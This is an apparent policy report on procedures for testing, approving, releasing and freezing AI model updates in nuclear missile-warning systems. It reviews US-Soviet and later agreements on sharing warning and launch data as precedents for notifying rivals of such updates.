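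The team can run the trial for a fixed time or until the model has processed a fixed number of events. A one-month trial is easy to schedule, but in the earlier example of 2 million harmless events a year, it would cover only about 164,000. A version that raised four times as many false alarms as the old one would have about a 52 percent chance of raising none in that month. Waiting for 3 million events would provide much better evidence but take a year and a half.

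The season of a trial also matters. A summer trial could miss reflections of sunlight like those usually blamed for the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which came a few days after the autumn equinox. A trial can also mislead if the shadow version has a faster computer or cleaner data than it will have in service. Engineers would notice this if the model's output for the same recorded events changed after it entered service.

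Someone outside the development team then has to approve the release. Another office in the same service knows the system and can act quickly, but it may be under the same deadlines as the developers. A separate agency is more independent but probably slower, and few people have both the technical skill and the security clearance needed. The Air Force requires its independent testers to be separate from the developers in management, funding and technical work. The testers report suspected sabotage directly to the Safety Center.

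Approval fails if it becomes a formality. An office that never rejects an update, or that approves one faster than anyone could read the test results, is probably not checking much. Divided responsibility can also weaken checking, because each office may assume that another has done it. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) finds that too many organisations still share responsibility for American NC3, even though Strategic Command formally leads it.

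### Release, retraining and rollback

A state should install the new version on one sensor channel at a time, so that a fault cannot affect infrared and radar together. Starting with infrared would probably expose false alarms sooner, because the satellites detect so many harmless events. Starting with radar leaves the first alert from infrared unchanged but makes the radar confirmation less certain.

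In either case, engineers should watch how often the channels disagree. A rise in satellite alerts that radar cannot confirm suggests new false alarms, while radar tracks without an earlier satellite alert suggest missed launches. Evidence on missed launches will come slowly, because at about five real missile events a month, six months without a miss shows only that the miss rate is probably below 10 percent.

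A gradual release also leaves different versions running in different parts of the system, and such differences can last. According to Bowsher, about half of the differences between NORAD and the other command centres that the Air Force had recognised in 1980 remained in 1985. A gradual release therefore needs an end date. It also does not work for a model that combines both channels. Engineers could run the old and new versions of such a model side by side and show officers both results, but the officers would then have more to read in the few minutes available.

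Officers should train on the new version before it goes live. A briefing on average scores is easy to give but does not show them where the new errors are. They learn more from drills built on cases where the old and new versions disagree, though these drills take them away from their shifts. If the training has failed, officers will keep correcting errors that the model no longer makes and accept its new ones. This can be checked in the log, which records when they overruled the model and whether they were right.

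Rollback, the return to the previous approved version, could take seconds if that version is already running on a standby computer. Reinstalling it might take hours, far longer than a missile's flight. NORAD's communications system in 1981 had two computers, one processing live data and the other in reserve. In a similar system, engineers could leave the old version on the reserve computer for the first few months after an update. But an ordinary hardware failure would then also return the centre to the old version, with its known weaknesses.

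Rollback can fail because the old version cannot read data from a new sensor, or because it still has a security hole that the update closed. Engineers will find these problems in time only if they practise switching back.

The log should record every change, test, approval and exception, along with the reasons. Recording only decisions keeps the log small. If it also includes the sensor data and the model's outputs, investigators can replay an incident, and the replay must reproduce what officers saw. But the added data also makes the log extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

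In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander wrote that tests could not reproduce the precise failure that occurred in 1979. He could not say whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. NORAD also kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such data appeared two or three times a year.

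Strategic Command now expects its weapon test records to include the reasons for failures and for leaving out data, with enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation. The Air Force manual also requires developers to keep software and test records in a system where nobody can later deny having made an entry.

### The crisis freeze

A crisis freeze is a rule against non-emergency updates during a defined period of tension. It lets officers face the crisis with a version they know, and it keeps engineers from introducing a new fault when leaders are most ready to believe an alarm. No public rule seems to require one for nuclear warning software, but a state could adopt a freeze whether or not its rival did the same.

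The freeze has to cover every kind of model update, including changes to thresholds and input filters. It should also cover experiments on the live system, since NORAD's attempt to find a fault caused the alarm of 6 June 1980. Thresholds are the hardest case, because commanders may want to lower them just when false alarms are most dangerous. The rule could let commanders switch only between threshold settings that have already passed the full procedure.

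There are several ways to start a freeze:

| What starts it | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A higher military alert level | Fits existing routines | Leaders may delay the alert to avoid provoking the rival |
| An event on a fixed list, such as fighting between nuclear-armed states | Leaves little room for argument | Misses a crisis that nobody foresaw |
| An order from a senior official | Adapts to the situation | The official may be too busy to think of it |
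| An order from the warning centre's duty commander | Fast | May produce many unnecessary freezes |

It is probably best to combine the list with the duty commander's order. An unnecessary freeze of a few days does little harm, so it makes sense to let a fairly junior officer start one but require a more senior official to extend it.

Deciding when to end the freeze is harder. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days, but the war in Ukraine kept tension between Russia and NATO high for years, so a freeze that lasts "until tensions ease" might never end. A fixed term of, say, 14 days, with a written decision for each extension, would force someone to consider the drawbacks of continuing the freeze.

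The rule also has to cover updates made shortly before the freeze and those released after it. Developers who see a crisis coming may rush a half-tested version into service. If a properly tested version has been live for only three days when the freeze begins, officers hardly know it, but rolling it back is also a change. The approving office should decide in advance, for each update, whether to keep or roll back a version that new. Once the freeze ends, engineers should release the waiting updates one by one so they can more easily tell which one caused a new fault.

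A freeze may do little harm if it is short but can become dangerous if it lasts for months. As an invented example, suppose that a faint type of missile produces scores that average three standard deviations above the alarm threshold (a standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the model misses about 0.13 percent of these launches. If an ageing sensor then lowers the scores by a quarter of a standard deviation each month, the model misses about 0.2 percent after two weeks and about 2.3 percent after four months, or 17 times as many as at the start. During a long freeze, engineers should keep replaying reference events and testing the sensors to measure how much the model's performance has declined.

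An open security hole may be more urgent. An attacker has the strongest reason to exploit it in a crisis, and one who knows about the freeze can expect the hole to stay open. But a hurried repair may break something else, and an attacker could invent a threat to provoke such a repair. The first response should therefore be a measure that does not change the model, such as disconnecting the affected component or telling officers to distrust a particular kind of detection, although the centre may then lose a source of data.

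If that is not enough, someone must be able to grant an emergency exception. The warning centre's commander understands the operational need but is under pressure and may not be able to judge the code. An independent safety office can, but it may not see the urgency. Requiring both signatures is sensible if deputies are available at all hours. Neither the developers nor the supplier should be able to approve their own repair.

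Strategic Command's waivers for missed weapon tests suggest that the two should write down the risk, how much degradation might go unnoticed, and the steps to reduce the risk. The exception should expire after a few days unless the full tests confirm that the repair works. If every freeze brings several exceptions, either the definition of an emergency is too loose or the system was not ready for a crisis.

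### The pressure for speed

These steps could take more than a year for a major update, but current Pentagon policy calls for much faster adoption. In the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), the secretary orders arrangements with suppliers so that the latest AI models can be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The secretary signed the memo on 9 January, and the department released it three days later.

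The 30-day target applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from commercial AI companies. It could cover a commercial model inside a tool that summarises warning data, but would not normally cover a specialised model that classifies missile tracks.

Other parts of the strategy are broader. The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, and it states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute.

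The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, NC3 or missile warning, though a classified annex may. On a plain reading, the board could even waive the Air Force's certification rules for nuclear software, because these implement Pentagon policy rather than an act of Congress. There seems to be no public evidence that it has.

Congress has set its own limit, but it is vague. Hays cites a provision of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 under which AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle that carrying out a presidential launch decision requires positive human actions. The provision is a statement of policy and does not require tests for warning models.

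Slow updating has also done damage. Hart and Goldwater found that a typical upgrade to American warning systems took five to seven years, and that the computers were usually obsolete before they entered service. Bowsher reported that the design of NORAD's old system made software changes very difficult. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1994) reported that the program to replace the computers was eight years late and $792 million over budget. When a warning centre cannot change its software quickly, known blind spots take longer to repair.

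The best way to save time is to prepare the tests in advance. Bureaucracy can also move faster when leaders want it to. In the case of NORAD's test facility, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months. The Air Force manual advises programs with frequent releases to add resources for regression testing rather than shorten the tests.

The manual allows such programs to update ordinary software without certifying each release, provided that the nuclear code takes no input from it. This works for a maintenance tool, but a warning model is meant to inform people who make nuclear decisions. A predetermined change control plan would suit it better. For example, an approving office could authorise in advance the retraining of a classifier on one new missile, with fixed limits on regressions, and require a full review of any other change. This would speed up approval, though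 the engineers would still need enough events to test the retrained classifier.

### Proposals for stricter testing

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes a common US framework for judging these risks. Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write it together. The framework would cover false output from generative AI, automation bias, and attacks on data and software. Evaluators would test the AI together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

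The memo assigns Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to apply the framework. That choice has looked weaker since January 2026, because the new strategy makes the AI office responsible for fielding models quickly and measuring deployment speed. The office could still provide technical help, but final approval should come from elsewhere.

The federation's March 2026 report goes further, proposing a dedicated testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems, under which certificates for ordinary software would not be enough. The tests would cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation, cybersecurity, gradual loss of performance, and how well people and AI work together. The report offers this as an option for discussion, without the endorsement of every participant, and neither proposal appears to have become policy.

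Fail-safe reviews would periodically examine the whole system, including problems that build up over many small updates. The United States held one in the early 1990s under former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required another independent review, which was to include missile warning. That review's findings do not seem to be public.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, has urged all nuclear-armed states to hold such reviews. One review in a generation would be far too few for AI models, because a system with several major releases a year could change substantially before the reviewers finished their report.

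### Rules in other nuclear-armed states

Britain appears to have the nearest public equivalent outside the United States. The Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, published in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, cover AI across British defence throughout a system's life, but do not set out a public procedure for nuclear warning models. France has a published military AI strategy and a defence AI agency, but does not seem to have published a comparable rule for warning software.

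China has military standards for managing software development, and Russia has its own system of military standards. Neither country seems to have published rules on retesting or approving changes to a nuclear warning model. They may still have such rules, since the most relevant documents would probably be secret. Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but their statement did not mention AI or software changes.

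American officials could therefore present published texts and receive nothing similar in return. They might also have to admit that their most detailed rules do not cover missile warning.

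## What earlier agreements show states are willing to share

Nuclear rivals have exchanged information about missile warnings and launches since 1971. No known agreement requires a state to tell another when it changes its warning software, but past exchanges indicate what states will and won't tell a rival, even when both fear the same computer fault.

### Unidentified objects and interference

The earliest agreement was the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971; U.S. Department of State edition). It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the US-Soviet negotiations on nuclear missiles that began in 1969. Both delegations worried about accidental war, and a special working group looked for ways to exchange information after a nuclear incident.

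Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages go over the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow. Other articles require immediate notice of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and advance notice of missile launches that will extend beyond national territory toward the other side.

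The side that has the information decides whether an object is unidentified and whether the risk is serious enough to report, and it does not have to name the sensor or explain the cause. Article 1 is even looser, because each side promises to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary" and does not have to describe them.

It is hard to judge how well the two sides have complied with Article 3, because there seems to be no public list of notices given under it. The false alarm of November 1979 exposed a gap in the article's wording. A test scenario caused the alarm, so there was no object to identify, and it is arguable whether the duty to notify applied. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter within days to complain about the danger. His letter is a rare known case of one nuclear state objecting to a fault in another's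 warning computers.

The main weakness of Article 3 for model updates is that it doesn't cover a faulty update until the system produces a strange result, which could be months after the update enters service. The clause on interference could apply earlier. If American engineers discovered that someone had tampered with an update, and the tampering could create a risk of war, Washington would apparently have to tell Moscow, even if it suspected Moscow of the sabotage.

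The agreement has no end date, and Article 7 provides for consultations on carrying it out and on possible amendments. The United States and Russia could therefore discuss warning-model updates under this existing agreement, but China is not a party to it.

### The Year 2000 centre

The closest precedent began with a software fault. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might behave as if the year were 1900. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which Congress had set up, warned that the fault could disrupt missile warning and the processing that combines data from different sensors.

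In June 1998 John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, announced a plan to share warning data with Russia and other nuclear powers. He worried that screens in nuclear command centres might "go dark", according to Nextgov's *United States, Russia cooperate on Year 2000 nuclear risk* (1998). American officials feared that a Russian warning computer might show a false attack or fail completely, not that missiles would launch themselves. Peter Pry, a congressional staff member and former CIA analyst, told The Washington Times (1999) that he thought people had exaggerated the danger of a false attack, but he did worry about a complete failure. Russian generals who lost a radar might wonder whether an attack had begun.

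By February 1999 Russia had agreed to an American proposal for a temporary joint centre in Colorado. Garamone (1999) reported in *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* that American systems would supply data continuously and that the centre could go ahead even if Russia supplied none. A month later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and Russia withdrew from the project.

In Moscow on 13 September 1999, the US and Russian defence ministers revived the plan for a joint Y2K centre. The Pentagon release in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia Y2K Centre* (1999) shows that they signed only a joint statement of intent. This probably helped them open the centre in just over three months, because a treaty would have taken much longer.

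The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability was at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. Reports of its cost range from $4.5 million to $8 million, the figure in Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999). Around-the-clock shifts were due to run from 30 December until mid-January, according to Scoblic's *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia*. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators.

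The crews watched for launches with a range of 500 kilometres or more. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) lists seven facts they would share about each launch: its time, place and direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. The United States also promised real-time information about other alarming events, such as an aircraft that strayed across a border because of a computer fault (Kozaryn, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*, 1999). The Russian officers could pass all this to Moscow over a dedicated telephone line.

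Both sides held back data. The United States gave the Russians processed information but kept the raw sensor data at its warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain, 12 miles away. Russia supplied no electronic warning data, although its officers could have passed on information by telephone. A US defence official said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* that American officials had wanted data from both systems, but the Russians did not want to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of theirs. Russia also backed away from an earlier proposal to place American officers in Moscow, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*.

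Neither government seems to have shown the other how it was repairing its own warning software. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Edward Warner, who led a Pentagon team on a visit of several days to Moscow in early 1999, was still unsure afterward how much progress the Russians had made. The Washington Times put American spending on Russian weapons computers at $10 million, but that spending does not mean that American engineers saw any warning code.

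The two sides cooperated much more closely on the equipment that connected them. At a hearing in September 1999, Senator Christopher Dodd said that six of the seven direct crisis links between Moscow and Washington would fail without repairs (*Y2K & Russia*, Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000). The repairs succeeded. A fault in a shared telephone line affects both countries, and fixing it reveals little about how well either can detect a missile.

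If a Russian computer had shown an American attack while the screens at the centre in Colorado showed nothing, Moscow would have had to choose between its own data and assurances from an American air base, as The Washington Times pointed out. If the United States really were attacking, it would have every reason to send a false all-clear. The Russian officers could watch their American colleagues for signs of alarm, but they had no raw data to check the screens against. The centre would have helped most if Moscow already suspected a computer fault.

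Nothing tested this arrangement. Pentagon official Peter Verga reported on 1 January 2000 that no incident had met the centre's criteria (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2000). The crews had detected three Russian Scud missiles fired at Chechnya, but these were below the 500-kilometre limit. Hamre called the centre "an act of reassurance".

One quiet night is too little evidence to tell whether the centre made war less likely. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and an expert on Russian nuclear forces, had called it a Band-Aid that drew attention away from the decay of Russian control over its arsenal. Warner had not seen a high danger of a launch on false warning, but he said in an interview reprinted by the Acronym Institute that he still wanted both countries to have "effective systems they have confidence in". A state has the same interest in how a rival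 updates the AI models in its warning systems.

The Pentagon had one significant failure on the night of the Year 2000 rollover. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time, a ground station lost the ability to process data from some American spy satellites. Randle (2000), in *Blind Spy*, reported that the software patch meant to prevent Year 2000 failures had itself caused the breakdown. Engineers had tested each part of the patch but never the whole system, because that would have meant shutting down a critical computer. Hamre explained that the parts "proved out to work in segments" but failed when put together (Inside Defense). He also suspected that the tests had been unrealistic because the satellites were not yet where they would be at midnight on 31 December.

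A backup was running within two or three hours, but repairing the main system took more than two days. The failure did not affect the missile-warning satellites or their processing. If a similar patch had disabled missile warning, the centre in Colorado would have lost the data that Russia was supposed to fall back on.

Several features of the Year 2000 problem made cooperation easier than it would be for AI updates. Everyone knew the date the fault would appear. Both countries had inherited it from old programming habits, so neither had to admit to a failing of its own. The centre could also close after a few weeks. By contrast, a state chooses when to update a warning model, may do so several times a year, and may be responding to a weakness it wants to hide.

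A shared feed of launch reports is also a poor safeguard against a bad update in the system that supplies it. If an updated American model mistook sunlit clouds for missiles, the feed would carry the error to the Russian officers. They would have some protection only if they could compare the feed with independent Russian data, which Moscow would not provide in 1999.

### The Joint Data Exchange Center

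American officials hoped that the centre in Colorado would lead to a permanent one in Moscow, which Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed on in September 1998. On 4 June 2000 the United States and Russia signed a detailed agreement, The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000). It went well beyond the Colorado arrangement because Russia would also supply data from its warning systems, in near real time if possible.

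The reports were to contain the same seven facts as in Colorado. They would give times to the minute and the launch site to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude (a minute of latitude is less than two kilometres). But under Article 4, they would not identify the source of the data. The memorandum did not require raw measurements, the system's confidence in a detection, or false tracks it had rejected.

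The exchange would start with launches of the two countries' own long-range missiles and, with rare exceptions, their space rockets. It would later expand to shorter-range missiles and some launches by other countries. Each side would also report any foreign launch it believed the other's system might misinterpret.

The memorandum comes closest to a shared rule on warning software. Article 12 required the two sides to agree on how to certify the centre's hardware and software, and Article 8 provided for a test period of up to 100 days to find and correct faults. These rules covered only the centre's own equipment, so each state could still change the warning system that sent data to the centre without telling the other.

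The centre never opened. The usual explanation is that the two sides could not agree on taxes and liability for damage, although their dispute over missile defence also contributed. Article 15 prohibited construction until the liability agreements were in force, so an ordinary legal dispute could delay the whole project. A separate *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Funding Procedures* (2000), in the American Presidency Project's archive, made the work depend on available money and each country's export laws. In July 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to revive the centre, but the memorandum's original ten-year term ended the following June with nothing built.

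The loss may have been considerable. Blair told The Christian Science Monitor, in *US and Russia nukes*, that he and his colleagues had found that a combined warning system would perform 20 to 70 percent better than the two systems working alone. Still, the signed text shows that Russia was willing, at least on paper, to give the United States processed warning data. Negotiators on model updates would be wise to settle liability, taxes and export rules before they spend years on the technical details.

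### Notices of launches

On 25 January 1995 a research rocket took off from Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews, it looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps the start of a larger attack. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the notice never reached the defence ministry or the people who ran the warning system, for reasons that are still unknown.

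Accounts differ on how close Russia came to a nuclear launch. An article in the Congressional Record (1998) describes the first real alert in which a Russian leader had to use his nuclear briefcase, which connects him to the nuclear command system. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their briefcases. The Los Angeles Times reported that Yeltsin came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack, which implies a more definite plan than the other accounts do.

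The notice was accurate, but it was not delivered properly. A notice about a model update would be even easier to misdirect, because an official in a foreign ministry might not understand what it meant or who needed it. It would probably be meant for the analysts who have to explain strange behaviour by the other country's forces.

The United States and the Soviet Union already had a better procedure for their own long-range missiles. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) came out of arms reduction talks, after several earlier agreements had each covered only some launches. It requires each side to notify the other, at least 24 hours in advance, of the planned date, launch area and impact area for any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

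The notice is vague where precise details would expose something valuable. For a launch from a submarine, a state only has to name the sea or a quarter of the ocean. A quarter of the Pacific is roughly 40 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of Russia. The notifying state also chooses the size of the impact area. The notice stays valid for four days, and the state does not have to report a delay within that time or a cancellation.

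Under the rules for the Moscow centre, states would have reported the location of the same launch to within a couple of kilometres. By then the missile would have left the water and revealed the submarine's position to anyone with a suitable satellite. In both cases, the states were willing to give precise details of what their rival could already see.

Other countries have adopted similar notices:

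| Agreement | What it provides | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Advance notice of ballistic missile and space launches, with the general type, area, direction and time window, and yearly declarations | Voluntary; China and Pakistan have not joined |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | At least three days' notice before a window for ballistic missile tests | Does not cover cruise missiles |
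| China–Russia, 2009 | Notice of certain ballistic missile and space launches | Little public detail about the format |

The Hague Code shows that a voluntary practice can grow slowly. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the American centre that handles notices under the Code sent 46 and received none in 2017, then sent 114 and received 66 in 2022. Some of the increase may reflect a change in how other countries delivered their notices.

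The agreement between China and Russia suggests that Beijing will accept routine messages that senior officials do not oversee, at least with a partner, although Gottemoeller and Zhukov doubt that it is comfortable with such messages. China also gave the United States some advance notice when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, even though no treaty required it to. But giving notice once is far from accepting an obligation to notify a rival regularly.

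India and Pakistan have kept notifying each other of missile tests through several crises, but their 2005 agreement covered neither cruise missiles nor maintenance. On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan. Two days later, India acknowledged that it had fired the missile by accident during routine maintenance, which in this case turned out to be more dangerous than a planned test.

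Launch notices would be difficult to adapt for software. A missile test has a location, a direction and an end, whereas an update can affect every later report from the warning system. A notice that gave only the installation date would not show whether the new version was safer. Including the reason for the update would make the notice more useful, but the reason is what a state most wants to keep secret.

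### The channel that carries the notices

American and Russian launch notices pass through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to set up in September 1987. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted centres that could also discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. The governments settled for a secure channel that carries messages in agreed formats.

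This narrow role has probably helped the channel last. The staff do not need a political decision for each message, because the governments have already agreed on what to send. They also contact each other every two hours to test the line. The channel can carry other messages when necessary. On 11 September 2001, the United States used it to tell Russia that American forces had gone to a higher alert level and that the alert was not directed at Russia.

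Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, in February 2023, but the United States kept sending notices under it until June. Both countries said they would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Gottemoeller and Zhukov found that, as of October 2023, the communications line was still working and its operators exchanged test messages several times a day.

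New START expired on 5 February 2026. The 1988 agreement does not depend on it and has no end date, and there seems to be no public sign that either country has closed the channel. But the channel has lost most of its routine work. In 2022 the American centre exchanged 2,073 New START messages with Russia, and only 16 under two older treaties on nuclear explosions. There appear to be no public figures for traffic since the expiry, so anyone who plans to use the channel should first find out how well both countries still staff it.

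The centres have also carried notices about cyber incidents since 2013. These resemble notices of model updates more than missile launch notices do, because they concern events inside computers. The American centre's table shows only 26 from 2017 to 2022, including those exchanged with other European countries. States evidently find such notices harder to send, or see fewer reasons to send them. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) uses Cold War experience to assess a new channel for AI incidents between the United States and China. That channel may face the same problem.

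### Rules for dangerous encounters

Some Cold War agreements regulated behaviour and required much less disclosure. By the early 1970s, American and Soviet warships had come close to disaster several times by following and harassing each other. In the incidents-at-sea agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks on each other's ships. Officers met every year to review what had gone wrong.

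The agreement also required public warnings of dangerous activities on the high seas. A warning could close an area to ships and aircraft without identifying the hazard, as the U.S. Department of State notes in its history of launch notices. The navies did not have to explain their missions, and the rules did not cover submerged submarines.

They kept the agreement reasonably well. The meetings continued through the tensions of the 1980s, though serious incidents still occurred. In February 1988, for example, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Each navy could bring its logs and photographs of such an encounter to a review meeting. Two warning centres could not compare records of a model update in this way, because only one of them would have witnessed it.

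The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities extended this approach to forces on land and in the air. It covered accidental border crossings, dangerous lasers, tense areas where both sides had forces, and interference with command networks. The United Nations (1990) treaty text defines this interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that transmit signals and information for controlling forces.

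That definition fits radio jamming well, but it may not cover corrupted training data, which would leave every communication link working. A new agreement against tampering with warning models would therefore need its own definition. It would also need a way to identify the culprit, which is much harder when someone secretly changes a supplier's software than when one ship rams another.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

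Model updates are a matter of domestic safety, and the best precedent for sharing safety methods is probably the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, when many people feared that a rogue officer or an ally might seize a weapon.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan and explained why they made both sides safer. As far as the public record shows, the United States did not give Moscow circuit designs, details of how the locks fitted into the weapons, or codes.

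Later requests for practical help ran into the same limit. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration reportedly turned down a Chinese request for information about the locks because sharing it might have revealed too much about American weapon design. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan secure its arsenal but reportedly withheld the locks themselves. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

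This experience suggests that states can share principles for updating models carefully more easily than they can share the tools. A government could explain, without showing its model, why someone outside the development team should approve an update or why engineers need an earlier version they can restore. A state would probably be as suspicious of a test program supplied by a rival as Pakistan would be of an American lock in one of its warheads.

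The comparison is limited because the lock's basic principle stayed useful for decades, while methods for testing AI models may be out of date within a few years. A lock also works even if the rival knows it exists, but a detailed account of a warning model's tests could show the rival where to look for weaknesses.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could exchange data on their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. The leaders of the five reaffirmed in January 2022 that they intended to maintain such measures. Rules for updating warning models could count as one of these measures, although the leaders did not mention them in their statement.

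### Launches are visible and updates are not

A state that sends a false launch notice is likely to be caught. The satellites used to detect an attack also detect missile tests, so the other side can compare the notice with what happened. It will detect a launch that nobody announced, and it may see if an announced missile comes down in the wrong area. This gives both sides a reason to send accurate notices even though they distrust each other.

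Unlike a missile launch, a model update produces no heat or radar track that other states can detect. A new contract or an official announcement may indicate that a system is changing, and a spy might learn more, but a rival will rarely know when an update was made or what it does. A government could report a major change as minor, or declare a freeze on updates during a crisis and keep installing them. Outsiders might discover this only when the warning system failed, or not at all.

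A state could also give a false notice without intending to deceive. On New Year's Eve 1999, Pentagon officials said repeatedly that the date change had not affected American defence systems, as CBS News recalled in *Blind Eyes In The Sky*, but the ground station for spy satellites had already failed. Hamre disclosed the failure the next day and said he had not known about it the night before. If a government can misjudge its own software during such a closely watched event, its assurances about a routine model update deserve some caution too.

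States have sometimes made promises about software that others could not check. In January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. This only changed the targeting data, so neither side could confirm that the other had done it. The Los Angeles Times noted in 2000 that the United States could aim its missiles at Russian cities again in less than a minute. The promise signaled goodwill at a time of better relations, but military planners could not safely rely on it.

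States have developed ways to check some things that satellites cannot detect, such as exchanging data from missile tests and inspecting warheads through equipment that hides their design. These methods apply to a missile or a warhead, but when a state updates an AI model, there is no equally obvious object to inspect.

A working joint warning centre might have provided some indirect evidence. If both countries reported every launch they detected, and one stopped reporting a type of launch that it used to report, the other could infer that something had changed. It would not know whether the cause was an update, a broken sensor or a decision to withhold data, but it would have learned about a possible blind spot in its rival's defences, the kind of weakness Russia refused to reveal in 1999.

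## Who would talk, and in which forum

No official forum seems to have taken up model updates. Since 2024, however, governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear risk, and some of these have led to meetings where updates could come up.

### What governments have agreed so far

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the American wording that Lonergan quotes. Neither government would break this commitment if its president ordered retaliation after a badly updated model reported an attack that was not happening, because a human would still have made the decision. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have not formally renounced one.

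Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 came closer to creating a forum. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and announce a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

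Neither government has publicly defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. A false alarm from an updated warning model might count as an incident, but a risky update that had not yet caused trouble almost certainly would not.

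It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected a dialogue in Shenzhen on testing methods and the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but there seems to be no public account of a separate session. The governments may have postponed the session or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

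The American and Chinese accounts of that conversation differ. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers first to human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to "major military actions" and launching a "major military operation". Only the first phrase is broad enough that it could cover a warning centre, since a launch report is not a military operation. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Without a published text, negotiators should not rely on Bessent's version.

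On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin held the first summit of their three countries. In a four-point statement (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. They gave no time frame (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

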